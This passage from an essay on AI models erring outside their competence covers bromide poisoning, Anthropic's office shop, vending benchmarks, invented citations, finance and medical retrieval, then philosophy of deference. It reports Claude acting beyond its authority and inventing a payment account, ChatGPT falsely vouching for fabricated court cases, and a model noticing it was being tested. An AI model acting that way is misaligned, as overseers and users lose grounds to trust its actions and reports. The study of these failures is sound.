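People make similar errors when they leave their own field. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C for colds, schizophrenia and cancer, which the best available evidence doesn't support. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, disputed that HIV causes AIDS. People jokingly call this Nobel disease. In 2019 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called the general habit epistemic trespassing, which means relying on competence in one field to pass judgement in another where one lacks it. Nobody has shown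 that laureates do this more than other scientists, and they may simply get more attention when they do. Paul Nurse, a laureate in medicine, noticed that after he won the prize, journalists began to take him seriously on subjects he knew little about.

According to Ballantyne, a trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a model has read a great deal of the published evidence in almost every field. Its gaps are more varied, as four kinds of case show.

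### The salt substitute: a question without its purpose

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the literature only discussed cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

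Bromide is toxic in such quantities. Within a day of his admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He recovered over three weeks.

His conversation with ChatGPT is lost, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what it replied. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning. They put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, one of the two versions he could have used. The reply listed bromide as a replacement for chloride and included a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

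That answer is acceptable as chemistry. A doctor or dietitian would have asked what the substitute was for, and would then have seen that nobody should eat bromide as a seasoning and that the man's plan kept the sodium, the part of salt the health advice was about.

Specialist knowledge also exposed the error. At first he told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed far too much chloride, a strange result for someone who had stopped eating it. Bromide can register as chloride on that common type of test, and the doctors worked this out with a poison control service. He told them about his experiment only as he improved.

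A stronger model could have avoided this error. ChatGPT could not know the man's purpose, but it could have asked, or warned him in case he meant to eat the bromide. There is some evidence that later versions do better. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a news article about the case, describes a retest in which ChatGPT distinguished several possible purposes and mentioned bromide only for cleaning and disinfecting. OpenAI told Live Science in 2025 that it trains its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. However, one retest is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would handle other toxic substitutes, because developers may have fixed this well-known case and the person repeating the question already knows the danger.

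### The office shop: commercial practice

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude had to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over the office chat system, and asked people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, to fill the fridge. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the results, says that Anthropic would not hire Claude for the job.

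Claude made some mistakes that even a novice shopkeeper would avoid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone questioned this, Claude called it an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

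An experienced shopkeeper would have checked what an item cost before quoting a price, and would have treated a friendly request for a discount as the start of a negotiation. Claude had surely read this advice many times. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. If so, the shop lost money partly because Claude carried over a habit from assistant work, and not only because it lacked experience of running a shop.

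The errors were found quickly because the shop had a bank balance and customers who could see the prices, two safeguards that most advice lacks.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the next phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also showed Claude what each item in stock had cost, let it check prices with a web browser, and made it research every new product before quoting. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can say how much the stronger model contributed, but the company counts making Claude follow a procedure among the changes that helped most. An AI "chief executive", a second copy of the same model, helped much less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

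The newer models still made mistakes that an insider would have caught. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both AIs were enthusiastic, and the chief executive drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures. Claude, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to recruit an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both laws are public, and a model could have looked them up. The models lacked the habit of considering whether an unusual contract was legal before agreeing to it.

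### What later models do in business

Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco with a Claude-based manager called Luna and a budget of $100,000. According to *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer, 2026), just under $62,000 was left after about four months. The shop had taken in around $25,000 from 800 sales, and the computing for Luna alone had cost about $26,000. Luna planned to have no price tags and make customers phone it for each price, but the human staff overruled it. Luna also priced a book at $48 when its label gave the regular price as $25.

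Luna also lacks basic facts about the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a magazine report that Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson ignores some instructions to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

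Backlund, one of the founders, told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately, but that making a profit might need something more strategic. He may be right, but the experiment can't establish that. Many new shops with human owners lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a comparison shop with the same rent and a human manager.

A simulation makes it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, while some suppliers try to cheat it and others go bankrupt. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. That is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make, a figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

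Newer models usually do better on this test, but not always. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. That gap could be chance, because each model had only a handful of runs. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. It also realised that it was in a test, remembered details from the published paper about the test, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the set-up. Its low rank may therefore reflect suspicion as much as poor business sense, but having read about the test did not make it good at the task.

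The newest evidence is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five real online businesses. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, and that the models had no human help and could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. Claude's businesses made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so these losses are little evidence of whether the models are worse than people. But they show that a model able to prove hard theorems won't necessarily find ordinary commerce easy.

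### References that do not exist

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed a computer system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cost the government about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of and that was outside her field. The book and several other cited sources didn't exist, and the report attributed words to a federal judge that the judge had not written.

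Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, the OpenAI model from the tutoring experiment. The firm didn't publicly blame the model for the false references, though language models produce errors of this kind. The department said that the findings still held. That may be true, but readers of the original report couldn't tell which findings rested on real sources.

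In a 2023 New York court case, a lawyer suing the airline Avianca asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions supporting his argument that his client had not sued too late. It supplied several, with names, dates and quotations. He asked whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that the others were in the standard legal databases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

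Someone who worked in either field would have spotted a nonexistent book or looked up an unfamiliar case. For a model, whether a particular book exists is the same kind of fact as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss. Claude made a similar mistake in the office shop when it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Whether a stronger model would have avoided the error depends on which sources it could access. A model that can search a library or a legal database can confirm that a source exists before citing it, and one that can't should say so. But a working link shows only that the source exists, so someone still has to read it to check whether it supports the claim.

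### Money questions: current rules and personal circumstances

In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reported a study in which chatbots got most financial questions wrong. A month earlier, Bisaha (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* that experts think AI can get the fundamentals of personal finance right but may struggle with nuanced questions. Both reports can be right, because a test's result depends on how many of its questions go beyond the fundamentals. A saver should therefore consider the kind of question she is asking more than the overall score.

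A model can answer wrongly because it lacks both current information and facts about the user. Suppose an American saver under 50 asks in 2026 how much she can pay this year into a Roth IRA, a retirement account from which withdrawals are usually tax-free. A model relying on old training text answers $7,000, which was the limit for 2025. The 2026 limit is $7,500, but she can't contribute anything because she is single and earns $180,000, which is above the income limit for contributing.

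A financial adviser would have asked about her income, whether she was married, and whether she had already paid into another account of this type, because a single limit covers all such accounts. The model's answer looks reasonable to her, so she may learn that it was wrong only from a tax bill, since she owes 6% of the excess contribution for every year she leaves it in the account.

The two gaps in the answer need different treatment. A current AI advisor with web access can find this year's limit, so better technology largely solves the problem of the outdated rule. Her income isn't on the web, so even a more capable advisor has to ask for it, or at least say that the answer depends on it.

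### Warning signs a non-specialist can see

The easiest sign to notice is a lack of clarifying questions. ChatGPT 3.5 answered the chloride question without finding out what the replacement was for, and the saver's model answered without finding out what she earned. A request for a definition needs no clarifying questions, but when a professional would normally want to know more before advising, an immediate and complete answer relies on assumptions about the missing details, which may be unstated.

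Advice that never mentions local conditions is also suspect. The manager can check whether every sentence would fit a hospital in another country equally well. If so, the model has used nothing specific to his hospital. The $3 Coke Zero fails this test because that price would be reasonable almost anywhere, but not next to a fridge where Coke Zero is free.

Exact figures and references deserve attention when they come without a source that the reader can open. People tend to take precision as a sign of care because a person who quotes a page number has usually seen the page, but that inference is unsafe with a model. The invented court decisions had dates and quotations, and the false payment account was specific enough for customers to try to use. The Avianca case also shows that asking the same chatbot whether its sources are real doesn't verify them.

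The last sign is a standard answer to an unusual case. Even non-specialists who may not know what is medically or legally unusual often know what is odd about their own situation. The man with the bromide wanted to avoid chloride, but everything he read was about sodium. The saver earned far more than most people. A user can write down two or three such oddities before reading the advice, then check whether it addresses any of them.

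The hospital model's answer shows all four signs to some degree. It recommended a change without asking how patients get home. Its list of clinical criteria would suit almost any medical ward, and it doesn't mention the villages, the last bus or the closed pharmacy. The 90% came with no record behind it, although the manager can at least open the studies. And the ward serves elderly people in places without evening transport, while the answer deals with elderly patients in general. The manager had described only the rule and the ward's occupancy, so part of the fault is his. (How to give the model what it lacks is the next task.)

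Some errors will not show these signs. The onion contract was illegal even though it named suppliers, gave a price range and dealt with the engineer's unusual request in detail.

### Why collected failures give no error rate

Stories like these don't show how common such errors are. Psychiatric Times (2025) published a search for harms from chatbots between November 2024 and July 2025, and described the result as necessarily anecdotal because nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. A doctor writes a case report about the man who ate bromide, but not about someone who asked the same question and bought potassium chloride, a common salt substitute. Errors that nobody recognises also go unreported. Rudge spotted the nonexistent book cited in Deloitte's report because he knew the field, and a report on a subject with fewer attentive specialists might have gone unchallenged.

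Surveys only partly fill the gap. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. This figure depends on people remembering their losses, and an investment can lose money even when the advice was sensible. It also doesn't show how many answers were wrong or how many people gained. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with an interest in the result.

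The warning signs have the same problem because they too come from failures. Suppose the manager has 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks each answer in which the model asked no questions.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked nothing | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| Model asked questions | 2 | 60 | 3% |

Here, the model asking no questions is a useful warning sign. Answers given without questions are about seven times as likely to be wrong as the others, though nearly four out of five are still right, so the manager should check them rather than discard them. But if the model had also asked nothing in 72 of the 90 right answers, 10% of answers would be wrong whether or not it had asked anything, and the sign would be useless. A collection of failures can't distinguish these two cases because it includes only the wrong answers, which are the same in both.

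The manager can get the other column from the old cases he uses to test the model. Before looking up what happened to each patient, he notes whether the model asked any questions and whether it used any fact specific to that patient. Fifty cases with a handful of errors are too few to establish how well the absence of either predicts an error, but they will show him whether one or the other is missing from almost every answer. If so, he can't use its absence to decide which answers to check.

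## Supply the domain knowledge the AI lacks

So far the manager has told the model only the ward's rule and its occupancy, but he can tell it much more. How much this helps depends on whether he supplies recorded knowledge, local facts or judgement learned through practice, and the wrong material can make an answer worse.

### Recorded knowledge

A general-purpose model has probably been trained on the standard medical textbooks, but not on a particular hospital's discharge policy, and its training may not include last month's guideline. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Someone chooses trusted documents, and software splits them into short passages. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning, typically by converting the question and every passage into lists of numbers and comparing them. It adds the best matches to the prompt,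 and the model uses them to answer, ideally citing them.

Models often adopt the information they are given, even when it is wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records and other facts, each with a document that contained the answer. When a model's unaided answer was wrong and the document was right, the model switched to the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. But when the unaided answer was right and the document had been altered to be wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

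One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 when unaided. Given the unaltered page, it answered 30. When the researchers changed the dose on the page to 45, it answered 45, and when they changed it to 300, it went back to 20. Models were generally less likely to adopt absurd errors than plausible ones.

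Newer models still have this weakness. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on medical questions. Adding one false but plausible sentence in favour of a wrong answer cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest without the sentence, at 83.5%, but fell to 29.9% with it. Falsehoods worded like a guideline or a discharge note were the most effective, overturning 69.5% of answers that had been right.

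Zhou and colleagues wrote those sentences to mislead, so a hospital's library should contain few like them, but it may well contain an expired protocol that sounds just as official. The manager should remove old versions and give the model more than one source on any important point. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true statement alongside the false ones, average accuracy stayed close to its original level, at 70.5%, although 18.7% of the right answers still became wrong.

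Irrelevant text can also reduce an AI's accuracy. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added an irrelevant remark to each question in a medical exam set. In one question, a boy with a urinary infection joked that his favourite mystery novel had a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o inferred from this that the virus had single-stranded DNA. Such remarks lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of remark. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. Adding passages from a respected medical textbook also lowered most models' scores.

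The stronger models were much harder to distract, and the commercial ones lost less than 4% on average. Small models remain vulnerable. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, October 2026) reported that nine open models lost 19 to 32 percentage points when given remarks that the researchers had selected for being misleading.

Ordinary retrieval returns a lot of irrelevant text. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged each stage of the process for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 passages was relevant. GPT-4o's answers were factually sound 68% of the time without retrieval and 62% of the time with it. When retrieval found no passage on an essential point, the models also tended to leave out things they would have said unaided.

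Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and removed irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgements. This beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested, but the two strongest models did no better than they did without retrieval. Those tests mostly covered general medicine, which a strong model already knows. Retrieval did help a weaker model on the specialist questions from She and colleagues. It is therefore most worthwhile for documents that the model can't have learned from, such as the hospital's own policies and very recent guidance. The manager should read the passages himself, because he can often see that one is out of date or about children even if he can't judge the medicine.

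### Local facts

Someone has to tell the model about details it lacks, such as the last bus, and people are bad at knowing what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to act out. Each had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

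When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more symptoms later. One user whose scenario involved gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions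 per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, which it partly is, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

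The models date from 2024 and the participants were acting, so the exact figures may not hold today. Developers can also build systems that are better at drawing out information. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports expert-level performance from an AI that conducts whole consultations. But most people still use an ordinary chat window, and the manager is worse placed than Bean's participants, who had all the facts in front of them, because he didn't know about the bus until the nurse told him. The model's questions should therefore go to her as well as to him.

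### Training a model on the hospital's records

A hospital's patient records also hold many local facts, and some hospitals train their own models on them. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes Lang1, a small model trained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of notes from NYU Langone and 627 billion tokens of internet text. The researchers then trained it further on old notes labelled with what happened next. One task was to read a discharge note and predict whether the patient would return within 30 days, which is close to the manager's problem. The other tasks were to predict deaths in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and refused insurance claims.

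The revised paper (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives averages over the five tasks. AUROC here measures how well each model ranks patients by risk.

| Model | Trained on labelled outcomes from the hospital | Average AUROC | Range over the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 (1 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama (70 billion) | Yes | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
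| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | No | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Yes | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

As Lang1 trained on more of the notes, it did better on comprehension tests, but its predictions stayed near or below chance until it also trained on the outcomes. Kahneman and Klein say something similar about people, who need feedback as well as exposure. Without such training, DeepSeek R1 did well only at predicting deaths, where it scored 0.942. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death appear often in published medical writing, unlike the signs that an insurance claim will be refused.

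*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found something quite different. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, with no local training, scored 0.876 at predicting readmission from notes at a Boston hospital, while the best of the older, smaller language models that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.760. The specialist models did better on structured records, such as tables of test results, if they had plenty of data. The two studies used different patients and different comparison models, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement, if any, is about general-purpose models. Both also tested models that are now old. A hospital can't settle the matter from these papers, and should test any model it is considering on its own past cases.

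Training Lang1 cost about $180,000 in computing, which a large health system can afford more easily than a regional hospital. A regional hospital may be able to borrow a model trained elsewhere. In predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, a version of Lang1 trained on New York outcomes scored only 0.012 lower than one trained on Boston outcomes.

Even a very good prediction model would have the same gap as the manager's old cases, because it learns only who comes back under the present rule.

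### Practised judgement

The AI can't retrieve what nobody has written down, and the nurse says she can't explain what she sees. A written record of her decisions leaves out the cues she relied on, and a list of rules doesn't cover when to break the rules.

*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) gives some idea of how far models are from this kind of judgement. The benchmark tests how well models can contribute what a particular specialist would have said at a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields discuss a cancer patient's treatment. The best of nine open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 out of 5 for matching the real specialists, and medical models did no better than general ones. On average, the models came closest when the specialist had asked a clarifying question, and did much worse when the specialist had discussed the evidence. The specialists may have been wrong, so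 a low score doesn't prove that a model's advice was bad. The test also didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Interviews recover some practised judgement if they cover particular cases, as they did with the neonatal nurses. If asked "What makes a patient unfit to go home?", the nurse will probably recite the textbook. It would be better to ask about the last patient she kept back, including what she noticed first, what she expected to happen, and what would have changed her mind. Her answers are guesses about her own thinking, so the manager should check each sign she mentions against outcomes.

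Records of past decisions can supply what the nurse doesn't think to mention. In the tutoring experiment, GPT-4o learned slightly more from records of experts at work than from interviews with them. For the ward, each example should include what staff knew at four o'clock, what the nurse wanted to do, what the doctors did and how the patient fared. The examples should include her mistakes and her uneventful successes, or the model will get the same distorted sample that she remembers. Twenty examples in a prompt can't replace the hundreds of thousands of labelled notes available to Lang1, but they may show the model which kinds of patient she worries about.

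A small, reversible trial goes further because it creates feedback that neither the nurse nor the model has. The hospital could relax the rule for eight weeks, only for patients who meet the clinical criteria, live in town and have someone at home. The nurse could stop any discharge but would have to record why. Suppose 40 patients go home this way, and 11% of such patients normally return within a month. Even if the trial added no risk, seven or more would return about one time in seven, but twelve or more would return less than one time in a thousand. So the trial could reveal a very large increase in returns but would miss a modest one. The manager should decide beforehand what would end the trial, including any single serious harm.

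### Briefing the model about the ward

1. State the decision and its purpose. The manager wants to free beds without sending anyone home to danger, and he might get the same beds from earlier morning rounds. The model can't suggest that if he asks only about the rule. The man who ate bromide shows how badly an answer can go wrong when the purpose is missing.

2. List the local facts, with a source and date for each. Here they include the last bus at five, the closed pharmacy, how many of the patients live alone, who can visit them at home in the evening, and how many beds the rule actually blocks. He should leave out patients' names and anything that has no bearing on the decision. He should also leave out which answer he is hoping for.

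3. Attach the current discharge policy, the relevant guideline and the studies themselves. The model should quote the passage behind each claim and mark any claim that comes only from its training.

4. Make the model ask before it advises. A suitable instruction is: "List the questions whose answers could change your recommendation, and say how each would change it." The manager passes them to the nurse, the pharmacist and whoever arranges transport. If nobody knows an answer, he enters "unknown", and the model has to give advice that allows for either possibility.

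5. Add the nurse's account and the past cases, labelled as one experienced person's judgement. Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason not to dress her views up as hospital policy.

6. Ask for the recommendation in a new conversation that contains the finished briefing. The answer should name the patients to whom it applies and the facts on which it depends.

### Testing whether the briefing worked

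A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the new facts sensibly, and the model's own explanation is only weak evidence that it did. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the added remark described an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The model wrote that the parrot was a red herring, but then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells". When the researchers blocked the model's access to that remark, it answered correctly.

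The manager can delete or alter a sentence and ask again, much as Wu and colleagues altered their documents, although he can't block a sentence inside a commercial model. He should run each version several times in separate conversations, because answers vary even when the wording stays the same.

| Change to the briefing | What should happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bus and the pharmacy | The advice no longer treats village patients differently | Nothing changes, so the model was ignoring both facts |
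| Move the last bus from five to nine | Evening discharge becomes easier for village patients, but they still can't collect medicines | The advice stays the same, or drops every restriction |
| Add that a porter's uncle was readmitted elsewhere after a fall | Nothing | The advice becomes more cautious |
| Replace the current policy with the expired one, leaving its date visible | The model points out the date | The model follows the old policy without comment |

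Hong and colleagues found that the sentence with the most influence on an answer is often an important clinical finding, so strong influence isn't a fault in itself. The manager has to decide whether a fact deserves its influence. He can judge a bus timetable himself, but he needs a clinician to judge a blood pressure reading.

If he keeps the briefing, he should repeat his test on old cases with the same kind of material included, because results without a briefing don't show how accurate the model is with one.

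## Decide how much weight the advice gets

After the briefing, the manager has a better-informed answer from the model, along with his own view and the nurse's. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in his position should add a good advisor's view to his own reasons or replace those reasons with it.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, developed the idea of preemption to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. On this account, once a person recognises someone as an authority on a subject, the authority's view replaces the person's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that the person still has those reasons but stops weighing them. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry against the price of a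 ticket.

The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are on some range of questions, and you make up your own mind each time, then give the authority's answer some extra weight. Your error rate will match the authority's in the disagreements where the extra weight changes your mind, but you will keep your own, higher error rate in the rest. You can therefore reach the authority's level only by following it every time.

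The manager and the model disagreed on 30 of the 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model was right on 20 of those, so always following it would give him 10 wrong answers among the 30. Suppose he only leans towards the model instead, following it on 18 and keeping his own answer on 12. If he picks those 12 no better than chance, the model is right on 8 of them. He then gets 6 wrong by following it and 8 wrong by overruling it, 14 in all.

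But Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information available". Suppose the manager overrules the model only on 12 questions where he had a fact that it lacked, and the model was right on 4 of those. It must then have been right on 16 of the other 18. He makes 4 errors by overruling it and 2 by following it, for a total of 6, compared with 10 if he had followed it every time. His own reasons are worth keeping if they help him tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

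Lackey defends the total-evidence view, on which an authority's opinion is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the others. Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy hold versions of this view. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. On the preemption view, his opinion replaces everything she knows about men and women, so she has no grounds left for rejecting it.

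Lackey also objects that preemption could make a white supremacist's beliefs rational. Zagzebski allows people to accept an authority if they conscientiously judge that its beliefs will survive their own reflection better than beliefs they work out alone. Someone raised among white supremacists may well judge that her community meets this standard. The objection is weaker against deferring to an advisor whose accuracy somebody has measured, because the measurement doesn't depend on what the advisor's followers think of it.

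In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger argues that preemption goes especially wrong when the person and the authority already agree. A calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose the manager and the model both start at 50% on some claim, and each reaches 70% on separate evidence. Together, their evidence supports about 84%. If the manager discards his own reasons and adopts the model's figure, he stays at 70%.

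Preemption also tends to treat belief as all or nothing. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, points out that an expert can be more likely than you to be right and still not be reliable enough to believe. He discusses an English murder trial in which a self-described expert in ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that marks on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The appeal court ordered a retrial, and the case ended when the DNA in the marks turned out not to be the defendant's. The jurors surely knew less about ear prints than the witness, but nobody had shown that his confidence was justified.

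### Limiting authority to a field

A defender of preemption could reply that nobody is an authority on everything. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) describe someone who defers to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. In their account, you defer to an advisor if you would rather make any decision using the advisor's opinions than your own, as if you had given them power of attorney. Deference limited to the weather covers only decisions whose results depend on the weather.

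The manager can use this as a test. He might let the model decide anything that depends only on how many beds a set of discharges would free, but probably not everything that depends on whether patients come back.

Both questions belong to hospital management, so a limit set by field is too loose. *Expert authority and its assessment* accepts preemption but argues that authority is narrower than expertise. Whether an expert has authority on a question depends on how well founded the expert's belief about it is. This fits Kahneman and Klein's finding that people can be skilled at one task and poor at the next.

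Narrowing authority to single questions creates a different problem. The manager has to look at evidence about readmissions to find out whether the model's belief about them is well founded, but preemption requires him to stop weighing that evidence. Lackey had already concluded in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should never believe preemptively, even in selected kinds of cases.

That seems too strict as practical advice. If tests have shown that an advisor does better than the user on a narrow kind of question, and the user knows nothing relevant that the advisor doesn't, then giving weight to his own hunches will mostly add errors. Following the advisor is a good working rule there, with an exception for absurd answers. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says he would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but would conclude that she was crazy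 if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. So he still relies partly on his own knowledge of the world, even when he defers to her about the weather.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and people who have seen an AI succeed many times may assume that it has considered all of it. AI systems also show fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation, than a person would. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no grounds for it that she understands. This last point applies better to image classifiers than to chatbots, which readily give reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

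He therefore treats an AI's output as a contributory reason. A user should defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions:

| Condition | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated range | Nobody has tested the model on how a rule change affects a whole ward |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The manager may find some when he tests it on old cases |
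| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | The nurse disagrees, but her reliability on readmissions is unknown |
| The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider | The bus and the pharmacy, until he put them in the briefing; the nurse's unexplained worries, even now |

The first condition is enough to stop the manager from deferring on the rule change, though he can still consult the model.

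Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard and that narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since he wrote, but they still haven't been validated for the manager's question.

He says that users should add advice to their own reasons, but his rule allows only two options, deferring or holding back. The manager can't use it to decide how far to move when he partly trusts the model. That depends on why he trusts the model and how accurate the model is.

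### More information or better judgement

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Ned Hall, 2004) distinguishes two reasons to defer to someone. You defer to a database-expert because they have more information than you do, and to an analyst-expert because they are better than you at judging what the evidence supports, though they may have less of it.

Elga draws a similar distinction under different names and gives a formula for each case. Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain. If the advisor has all your relevant information and more, and you trust her judgement completely, you should adopt her probability:

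P(H | her probability for H is x) = x

Roussos (2020) notes in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* that deferring completely to an expert amounts to treating her as perfectly calibrated. Experts rarely are, but deferring to one may still give better results than keeping an uninformed opinion.

Now suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, puts the chance of rain at 5%. Her judgement may be excellent, but 5% is the wrong number for you to adopt. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If P′ stands for her probabilities and X for everything relevant that you know and she doesn't, then

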